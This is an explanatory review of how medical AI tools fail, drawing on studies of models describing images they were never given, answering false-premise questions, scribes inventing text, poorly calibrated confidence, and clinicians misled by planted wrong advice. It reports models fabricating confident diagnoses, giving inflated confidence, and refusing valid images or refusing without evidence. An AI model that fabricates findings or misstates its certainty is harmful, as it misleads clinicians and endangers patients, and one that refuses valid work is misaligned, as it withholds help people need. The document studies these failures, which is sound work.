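The Phantom-0 test has 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?". The models received each question as text alone, and GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. All the frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

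Some AI models gave specific answers when asked about images that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large acute stroke and named the artery involved when asked about a brain MRI. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

To see which diseases a model would invent, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose non-existent images of a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent single answers, but diseases together were much more common. They included heart attacks and melanoma, which require urgent action.

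This experiment used only one model, and the prompt stated that one image was attached. The results therefore apply best to software that tells the model an image is present when it isn't, and less to cases where a doctor forgets to attach one.

The direction of the error also seems to depend on the question. A model may invent a disease when given an open request for a diagnosis, but give false reassurance when asked a yes-or-no question. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat, then asked yes-or-no questions about whether named findings were present. Three of the multimodal models normally made some use of the image, but in this test every answer they gave was "No".

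### High scores without images

A model can also answer correctly without an image, which makes mirages hard to detect from test scores. Asadi and colleagues tested four frontier models on six standard benchmarks with the images removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images.

These percentages overstate what the models inferred from the text, because some correct answers were lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions in this test. A model that scored 75% with images would score about 50% by guessing at random without them, which is two-thirds of its original accuracy.

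*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer questions without the image. For 61% of the multiple-choice questions, at least one of the five models answered correctly, but five models guessing at random would have managed about 70%. On open-ended questions, where guessing rarely works, the figure was 17.5%. So some questions can be answered from their wording alone, but far fewer than the headline percentages suggest.

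In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without any of the images. On held-out questions, it outperformed every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It did so by learning patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, rather than by luck. A hospital that bought a product because it beat radiologists on such a test could therefore be getting a model that is good at the test but not at reading X-rays.

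Lotfinia and colleagues tested two radiologists and several AI systems on a balanced set of 200 cases. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

### Why a failed upload can pass unnoticed

When a clinician uploads a scan and types a question, the software sends the image and the text to the model as separate parts of one request, so the text can arrive even if the image is lost. The model then receives a question about "this chest X-ray" without the X-ray and writes a radiology report, because that is the kind of text that usually follows such a question. Unless the software checks that the image arrived, the clinician may see no error message, and the report looks like any other.

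Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to training, and their first explanation is mathematical. A model trained on images, questions and answers receives a penalty, called the loss, when it gives the correct answer a low probability. They prove that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

The first term is the lowest average loss possible for a model that ignores the image, and the second is the lowest possible for any model. The right-hand side is the information that the image (V) adds about the answer (A) once the question (Q) is known. If most training questions about a fracture come with an image of a fracture, the image adds little information, and ignoring it raises the loss only slightly.

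The second explanation is simpler. Ordinary training data contain no questions with a blank or unrelated image, so the model is never trained to respond to one. The experiments support this explanation more strongly than the first. Ahmed and colleagues' theory implies that rewarding a model for telling the right image from wrong ones should lower its mirage rate, but when they trained a model this way, the rate barely changed. Adding blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct answer, did lower it.

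Asadi and colleagues noticed that models acknowledged a missing image more often in consumer chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that hospital software would use. But this protection seemed to disappear when they added the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question. Software that assembles requests automatically might well add such a line before anyone has confirmed that the upload succeeded.

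### Newer models and wrong images

Later tests suggest that some models now decline to answer more often, though not reliably. *JMed48k* (2026) removed the images from Japanese medical licensing questions and found that GPT-5 refused to answer 11.2% of the time and GPT-5 mini 20.3%. The other models almost never refused.

Ahmed and colleagues removed the images from 451 radiology questions and gave the questions to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. On average, the models gave a substantive answer to 48%, explicitly declined 36%, and returned an empty reply to the rest. On a set of expert-level medical questions, they answered 80% and declined only 3%. These averages don't describe GPT-5.5 well, because it returned an empty reply to 79% of all the questions without images, and to 38% even when the images were included.

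Lotfinia and colleagues report the most encouraging result. With no image, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present. It also declined 1,599 of 1,852 questions when shown a picture of a cat, usually on the grounds that the picture showed no chest, but only 840 when shown random noise. Another model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "Yes" to every question whatever it was shown.

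An X-ray from the wrong patient is a harder problem, because it does show a chest. Lotfinia and colleagues took questions that each model had answered correctly and replaced the X-ray with one from a patient for whom the opposite answer was correct. A model that read the image perfectly would have changed its answer every time. The three multimodal models that made real use of the image changed only 48% to 54% of their answers.

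However, even a perfect reader would have missed the substitution and described the wrong patient accurately. Preventing this error depends on checking that the image belongs to the patient before the model runs.

Developers can train models to decline to answer more often, but this involves a trade-off. Ahmed and colleagues applied their training method to ten models, repeating it on some with different random seeds. The models produced mirages for 45% to 88% of blank or wrong images before training and 3% to 18% afterwards. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the same type as the correct one, such as a different chest X-ray.

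The trained models also refused some valid images, and the refusal rate varied widely between two training runs of the same model, InternVL3-8B. On one subset of the test, the first run produced mirages for 7.9% of invalid images and refused 4.5% of valid ones. The second reduced mirages to 2.0% but refused 31.6% of valid images, a higher rejection rate than the Thai nurses faced.

A separate program can also check the image before the model's answer reaches the user. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives an example in which the model Aya-Vision-32B received an unrelated image with a question about opacities near the right kidney, and replied that they appeared to be calcifications. The checking program measured how well the image matched the question, classified the image as unrelated and replaced the answer with a refusal.

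### Gaps in the record

A missing test result is harder to notice than a missing scan, since no record contains every possible test. In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such gaps matter by removing one category of information at a time from 469 written cases and asking Llama 3.3 70B for a diagnosis.

| Information removed | Change in diagnostic accuracy (percentage points) |
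|---|---|
| Laboratory results | −19.8 |
| Imaging results | −16.6 |
| Symptoms | −7.2 |
| Physical examination | −7.1 |

The ranking shows how much diagnostic accuracy a doctor can lose by entering the history without the blood tests. It isn't a reliable guide to how much each category matters in a clinic, because the cases came from examination questions and published challenges, whose writers may have put the decisive clue in a test result.

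Wong and colleagues also built a system that asks follow-up questions, choosing whichever one it predicts will reduce uncertainty most. When they removed every category of information at once, the system was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than a model that answered immediately. A simpler system that asked questions without this selection method achieved about 21 points of that gain. The "patient" was another AI model with access to the clinical record, so it could supply laboratory and imaging results that few real patients would know.

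Models are not very good at choosing what to ask for. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, gave GPT-5.5 incomplete versions of 181 cases that it could diagnose with full information. After three requests for more evidence, its diagnosis was right in 33.1% of cases. When a model that had seen the whole case (but not the diagnosis) chose three facts for it, accuracy rose to 73.5%. A quarter of GPT-5.5's requests were for information it already had. Letting it choose from a list of the available evidence didn't help, so awkward wording wasn't the only problem.

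Doctors can't know test results before choosing the tests, so 73.5% is an unfairly high standard. Still, GPT-5.5 had reached only 52.5% after 12 requests, so a clinician who gives a model incomplete information can't count on it to ask for what is missing.

A missing test can also be informative. Doctors in a cardiac unit tend to order an arterial blood gas test when they suspect serious breathing trouble, so its absence suggests that they were not very worried about the patient's breathing. Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness*, asked LLMs to estimate the risk of death for 500 patients from their laboratory tests. The models used this kind of information only when explicitly told to consider why a test might be missing; marking tests as "Not measured" was not enough.

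### Questions with a false premise

A doctor may ask about something that the record doesn't support. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,008 pairs of requests about real, de-identified hospital records. One request in each pair had an answer. The other differed by a single condition that left it without an answer, and the correct response was to say so and show why.

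One request was for the first insulin dose given after a patient's potassium first rose above 6.0 mmol/L. The record contained a dose at 09:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00 and no insulin followed it. An incorrect response reported the 09:00 dose. Its only error was that this dose came before the high result. The drug, amount and time were real, so a doctor who looked up the dose would find it in the record.

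| Model | Success on answerable requests | Success on unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Average | 62.2% | 37.9% |

Qiao and colleagues call the unanswerable requests "noisy", which is a little misleading because they changed the questions, not the records. The results measure how well a model detects a false assumption, but not how well it handles a record full of typing errors.

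A refusal could be wrong too. GPT-4.1 declined 80.6% of the unanswerable requests, but only 35.3% of those refusals were based on evidence that the request had no answer. If a model reports that a patient received no insulin when it merely failed to find the entry, a doctor might give a second dose.

Models also often fail to reject the premise of a multiple-choice question. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions, replacing the correct answer with "None of the above" so that every other option was wrong. On complex published cases with three wrong answers, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time and GPT-4o about 30%. When the replacement was "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it only 25% of the time, and when it was "I need assistance", only 20%.

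The "noise" in this test is extra wrong answers, so the test doesn't directly measure the effect of messy notes. The complex cases also include questions about what the doctor should do next, and an option that isn't the best may still be defensible. But a clinician who asks an LLM to choose between pneumonia and heart failure also gives it a short list of answers, and the patient may have a pulmonary embolism instead.

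In *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues gave six LLMs 300 short cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. Depending on the model, between 50% and 82% of the responses repeated or elaborated on the invented detail. A prompt that warned the models about possible inaccuracies reduced the average from 66% to 44%. These rates can't be applied to an ordinary clinic today because the models were older and the fabrications were deliberate, but they show that one false detail among true ones can be enough to mislead a model.

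### When one tool's error becomes another's input

AI scribes can now produce such phrases. They record a consultation, convert the speech to text and use an LLM to draft the clinical note. Both the transcription and the drafting can introduce errors.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful. They were more common in recordings with long pauses, and patients who are ill or struggling to find words often pause. The tests date from 2023, and speech recognition has improved since. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that a medical scribe built on Whisper by the company Nabla deleted the original audio, so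 doctors could not check a doubtful sentence against it.

The drafting step adds its own errors. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians examine nearly 13,000 sentences in notes that LLMs had written from consultation transcripts. They found unsupported content in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those errors to be major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. At that rate, if these errors were independent, a note of 30 sentences would have about a 36% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence. The models also omitted 3.45% of the relevant content.

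Once a doctor signs an AI scribe's note, the next tool to process it cannot easily distinguish invented statements from recorded observations. Suppose a patient says she has stopped taking warfarin, a blood thinner, but the scribe writes that she still takes it. At her next visit, another tool summarises her record and lists warfarin among her medicines. When she later comes in with a nosebleed, a doctor pastes the summary into an LLM, which suggests warfarin as the cause.

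This chain is an inference from separate studies of its parts, and a doctor or the patient could break it at any visit, though copying makes that harder. Qiao and colleagues note that health records already contain outdated and inconsistent information that staff have copied from earlier entries. If two later notes repeat the warfarin entry, the record contains three statements that she takes the drug, all from one mistake, and a model that compares the notes will find that they agree.

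## Do confidence scores, explanations and citations reveal a wrong output?

An LLM that attributes a patient's nosebleed to warfarin, when the patient has stopped taking it, may also give a confidence score of 95%, a paragraph of reasoning, or a link to a study of bleeding in people who take blood thinners. All three could look sound, because warfarin does cause nosebleeds. Signals like these help a clinician only if they tend to look different when the output is wrong.

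### Stated confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence score from an LLM is to ask for a number from 0 to 100. Researchers compare these numbers with the results using the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

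$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the total number of answers and B_m is the set of answers in bin m. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap (points) | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 | 7.5 |
| 85% | 30 | 24 (80%) | 5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 | 2.0 |

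The last column adds up to 11 points, an ECE of 0.11. The model is overconfident in the first two rows and underconfident in the third, but these gaps don't cancel out because the formula uses only the size of each gap, not its direction.

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of six LLMs on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties.

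| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5, but its confidence scores were a worse guide to its accuracy. Averaged over the six models, the expected calibration error (ECE) also varied by subject, from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Part of every figure is noise, because there were only 100 questions per specialty. Even a perfectly calibrated model that was right 90% of the time would typically show a gap of two or three percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy by chance, and a larger one if its answers were spread over several confidence bins.

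An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 doesn't imply confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten, although Boie and colleagues write that it does. A model that was always right but always stated 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.10.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't mean that the scores will help a doctor, because a model that gave every answer the same score could still be perfectly calibrated. To be useful, the scores must also be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, which researchers measure with the AUROC.

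*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The models' stated confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC ranging from about 0.5, which is chance, to about 0.7 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was the most extreme case, giving confidence ratings above 98 to 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones.

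The probability that a model computed for its chosen answer letter was much more informative, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.87. When GPT-4o's probability was at its highest, its answer was correct 98% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise, but 13% of its wrong answers were still in the high-probability group. The newest of these models date from 2024, and we can't tell from an ECE whether later models separate right answers from wrong ones better.

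A clinician using a chat window rarely sees these probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models because developers could not obtain those models' probabilities at the time. A model also divides its probability among the many possible wordings of a prose diagnosis, whereas an exam answer is a single letter.

Developers can correct overconfidence fairly easily if they have questions with known answers. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested two small open models whose raw probabilities had an expected calibration error of 0.242 to 0.486. Rescaling the probabilities with a single fitted number removed 82% to 93% of that error. Rescaling doesn't change which option a model picks, so Qwen2.5-7B still got 44% of the English questions wrong, but its error rate was only 9.8% on the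 fifth of questions where it was most confident.

Mariya also had the models return a set of options large enough to include the right one 90% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B's sets contained 63% of the options on average. The sets included the right option about as often as intended, but a doctor choosing between four diagnoses would not learn much from a tool that ruled out one or two.

Stated confidence seems least useful on the hardest questions. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) compared several ways of improving it on three sets of questions about medical images. On the hardest set, where the models were right only 20% to 24% of the time, no method gave a signal strong enough to separate right answers from wrong ones. Confidence may also be a poor guide to accuracy when models write prose. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between the models' confidence and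 their accuracy never exceeded 0.124.

### Agreement between repeated answers

When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the same birthday three times, it gave three different dates. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measure this kind of disagreement in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another run may produce a different answer. In their medical example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

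The software asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, however differently they are worded, and a language model makes that judgement. If p_i is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

(This is the simpler of two versions, which needs only the answers and not the model's internal probabilities.)

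Suppose a doctor asks an AI tool what is causing a patient's swollen lymph nodes, and the tool generates ten answers. Five give sarcoidosis as the cause, three tuberculosis and two lymphoma. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each gave a different diagnosis.

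Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, including one question set on the life sciences. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. For longer texts, they split the text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and asked the model those questions.

The grouping can raise false alarms. In one of their examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, so the method treated the model as uncertain. "Pneumonia" and "pneumonia in the right lower lobe" would cause the same problem, because only the second implies the other.

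*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 706 questions about radiology images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times, and the software discarded questions whose answers varied too much. The stricter of two limits was 0.3 in base-10 logarithms (0.69 nats), the entropy of an even split between two meanings, and the lymph node question would have failed it.

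GPT-4o's accuracy was 51.7% on all the questions and 76.3% on the 334 that passed. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 54.8% on all the questions and 68.3% on the 499 that passed. (The abstract gives 63.8%, but the paper's results for its two image collections combine to 68.3%.) With GPT-4o, each question cost about $0.72 and took about six seconds.

About two-thirds of the gain came from discarding the hard types of question. Of the 500 questions in the larger collection, 125 asked what was abnormal in the image, and GPT-4o got only 13.6% of those right. Just 11 of those 125 questions passed the filter, compared with 114 of the 125 about the type of scan. If GPT-4o's accuracy on each type had stayed the same, this change in the mix would have raised its overall score from 59% to about 73%, compared with the 79% it actually scored.

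Agreement between answers could mislead doctors on the questions about abnormalities, which are the closest to diagnosis. GPT-4.1 passed the strict limit for consistency on 31 of these questions but answered only three correctly, so a doctor who took its consistency as reassurance would have trusted 28 wrong answers.

This failure follows from the formula, which uses how often the model gives each answer but not whether the answer is true. Suppose the training text describes an outdated treatment thousands of times and its replacement only a few times. The model may recommend the old treatment in every run, giving an entropy of 0. Even if it gives the same wrong answer in only 90% of runs, ten samples will all agree about 35% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

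Newer models may repeat their errors more consistently. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on seven sets of questions, mostly about finance and general knowledge. When a model hallucinated, all its answers fell into one group in 39% to 99% of cases, depending on the question set. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

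The way they grouped answers may explain part of this. Their software used a similarity score with a fixed cut-off, and two long summaries that differ in one figure can score as almost identical. A version that used degrees of similarity reached 0.75 on the financial summaries, compared with 0.49 for the standard version. Token probabilities also caught some of the errors that semantic entropy missed, but a model can repeat the same wrong answer and assign it a high probability each time.

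Tests on medical questions have found repeated errors too. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under five styles of prompt on 77 of 200 questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found the problem in larger models as well. It measured confidence by the agreement between answers, and this confidence was too high for o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models, which did poorly on the problems.

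Asking a different model is only a partial remedy, because models share many errors. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) collected 7,010 LLM mistakes, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 3,390 of them. An LLM judge identified the mistakes, and medical experts confirmed only 215, so the proportion is rough.

### Heat maps and written reasoning

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output. It can show that a tool relied on the wrong evidence, such as a label in the corner of the X-ray when scoring for pneumonia. A tool that computes a risk score from a patient's record can list the entries that most influenced the score. AHRQ gives the example of a sepsis model that learns to associate sepsis with intensive care because most of its training cases came from there. If "intensive care" topped the list for a patient,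 a doctor would have reason to doubt the score.

A heat map shows which part of an image the software relied on, but not how it interpreted that part. A map centred on a nodule looks much the same whether the tool has correctly identified a cancer or mistaken a harmless scar for one.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided and 87.7% after seeing the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map brought this to 88.5%, but that increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons always saw the heat map last, after they had already corrected some of their mistakes using the prediction, so there were fewer left for the heat map to help with.

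People often like explanations more than these results justify. In a survey reported in the same review, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for understandability and trust. In another study, 118 people without medical expertise preferred explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the output to change. Higher trust is an improvement only if people trust the tool less when its output is wrong, and these ratings don't measure that.

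Some experiments could not have tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a wrong output. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. With that design, an explanation that led clinicians to accept all of the AI's advice would have produced excellent results.

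*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a more informative experiment, which gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. With explanations, clinicians were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. This is the best evidence in favour of explanations, but a combined score can improve even if clinicians accept more incorrect recommendations.

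Suppose a tool is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, clinicians accept 70 of the right outputs and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so they respond correctly 82 times. With explanations, they accept all 80 right outputs and 12 wrong ones, so they respond correctly 88 times. Their overall performance improves, but they now accept 60% of the wrong outputs instead of 40%. The review cites the same experiment as one of three that found over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

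A second review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, compared the four most-studied influences. Whether the AI was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI had the most consistent effects, while explanations and clinical expertise had less consistent effects. So explanations may well help with some tools and tasks, but a hospital can't assume that adding them will make its clinicians better at rejecting wrong advice.

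An LLM generates its written reasoning in the same way as its answer, so the reasoning may not accurately show how the model reached its conclusion. Models have even supported diagnoses with plausible findings from images they were never given. In *CURE-Med* (2026), which tested medical reasoning in several languages, the most common failure was a fluent, well-organised answer with incorrect clinical reasoning. Models matched the obvious symptoms to a disease without ruling out the alternatives. Models trained specially for medicine also made severe errors.

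An LLM's reasoning is still useful when it contains statements that a clinician can check separately. If its explanation of the nosebleed says "the patient takes warfarin", the doctor can ask the patient whether she does, which the answer alone might not have prompted. How convincing the explanation sounds is much weaker evidence, because a model can write just as fluently from a false premise.

### Citations

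Unlike a confidence score or an explanation, a citation points to a source outside the model. But that source may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support the claim but not apply to the patient.

Invented sources are the best-known problem. AHRQ describes a lawyer who in 2023 submitted a brief, drafted with ChatGPT, that cited six fictitious court cases. The citations were correctly formatted and plausible, so the error went unnoticed until someone challenged them. An invented medical reference with a real journal's name and a believable title can mislead a doctor in the same way.

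Retrieval makes this less likely. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends that tools draw their answers from approved sources, which reduces unsupported claims and lets the reader see where a statement came from. If the software creates each link from a document it has fetched, the document must exist, but there is no such guarantee if the LLM writes the reference list itself.

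A real link can lead to a source that doesn't support the sentence beside it. According to *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, retrieval can help less when a model struggles to reconcile the retrieved text with what it learned in training. The model might then give a dose from its training data and link to a page that recommends a different one. The source may also support only a narrower claim, as with the study of treatment-resistant depression.

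Even an accurate citation may not apply to the patient. A trial may show that a standard dose is safe but have excluded people with kidney failure, which the doctor's patient may have. In the warfarin case, even if the study of bleeding was real and the LLM summarised it correctly, it would not help explain a nosebleed in someone who had stopped taking the drug.

The three checks take very different amounts of work. A program can look up a title in an index within seconds. Someone has to read the relevant passage to find out whether the source supports the claim. Deciding whether the source applies to the patient also requires knowledge of the patient, which a search tool may not have.

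A vendor's assurance that every reference is real therefore covers only the easiest check. Suppose all of a tool's references exist, 85% support the claims attached to them, and 90% of those also fit the patient. Nearly a quarter of the cited claims would still lack a reference that both supports them and fits the patient. Software can help with the reading, as the claim-by-claim search by Farrow and colleagues did, but someone still has to check what it flags. Checking the listed references also won't reveal an important study that the tool left out.

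### What each signal can detect

Confidence scores, repeated answers and explanations all depend on the model whose output is in doubt, so all three can fail to reveal an error that the model has learned thoroughly. A citation gives the clinician independent evidence only if someone opens the source.

| Signal | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Some less reliable answers, if someone has tested the scores on similar questions | Errors with the same high score as correct answers |
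| Semantic entropy | Answers whose meaning changes from run to run | Errors that the model repeats, including those caused by a false entry in the record |
| Heat map | Reliance on an irrelevant part of the image | A wrong interpretation of the right part |
| Written reasoning | A false premise or faulty step that the clinician can check | A plausible error, or a gap between the written reasoning and what produced the answer |
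| Citation | An invented source, or a mismatch that appears on reading it | Relevant evidence that the tool left out |

Confidence scores, explanations and citations all accompany an output, so they offer little protection when a tool raises no alert. Karraz and Shahin argue that this risk grows as a tool earns trust, because the more a clinician believes it catches every case, the more reassured they are when it raises no alert. They suggest, for instance, that staff may recheck a patient's vital signs less often after a low sepsis score.

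## Do clinicians catch the errors, and do they diagnose better with AI?

Hospitals that use diagnostic AI usually count on clinicians to catch its mistakes. Researchers can test this safeguard by planting errors in the AI's advice and measuring how much worse doctors do.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports such a trial, which Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to see the recommendations unaltered and the other half to see versions with deliberate errors for three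 of the six cases.

Three doctors scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
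| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group's first-choice diagnosis was right about 62% of the time on the cases with planted errors, a drop of almost 29 points. Some doctors in that group may not have seen the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

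The trial was small, and its results cover 44 participants, while its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50. The trial also had no group working without AI, so its results don't show whether the doctors who received errors did worse than they would have alone or only missed a benefit that the other group got.

### Wrong advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows a known effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A mistaken referral letter or a senior colleague's wrong suggestion may mislead a doctor in the same way. If so, we can learn little about automation from the results.

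They are right about what this trial can show, because both groups received advice from the same source and only its accuracy differed. To isolate the effect of automation, researchers would have to keep the wording of the advice the same and change who appears to have written it. Doctors could first record their own diagnosis, then receive either the same text labelled as coming from an LLM or a specialist, or no advice.

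Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time without advice, and wrong advice lowers this to 60% if they think a specialist wrote it and 50% if they think an LLM did. The wrong information would then account for 15 points of the loss and the AI label for another 10. If accuracy fell to 60% under both labels, automation bias would explain none of the loss. The trial would also need to include correct advice, because doctors might be quicker to reject a good suggestion if they think it came from a machine.

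Patients are harmed either way, but the distinction affects what a hospital should do. A course on the weaknesses of LLMs is unlikely to help much if doctors are just as easily misled by a colleague's letter. Qazi's participants had taken such a course. (In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same team tested a different remedy on 72 physicians.)

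An older experiment found a much larger effect in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

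| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, and the first ten were correct, whereas Qazi's doctors could ignore the tool. That may explain part of the difference. Dratsch's study can't settle Zwaan's objection either, because no radiologist received the same ratings from a supposed colleague.

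At least one study, a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, did include an unaided baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, incorrect AI advice reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline. The article also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, but this presumably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

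### What an answer leaves out

Researchers chose the errors in these experiments, and an AI system's own errors may be of a different kind. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues measured the errors that AI systems make on their own. They took questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent electronically to specialists, and changed details to protect the patients' identities. This produced 100 cases in ten specialties, plus 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the recommendations.

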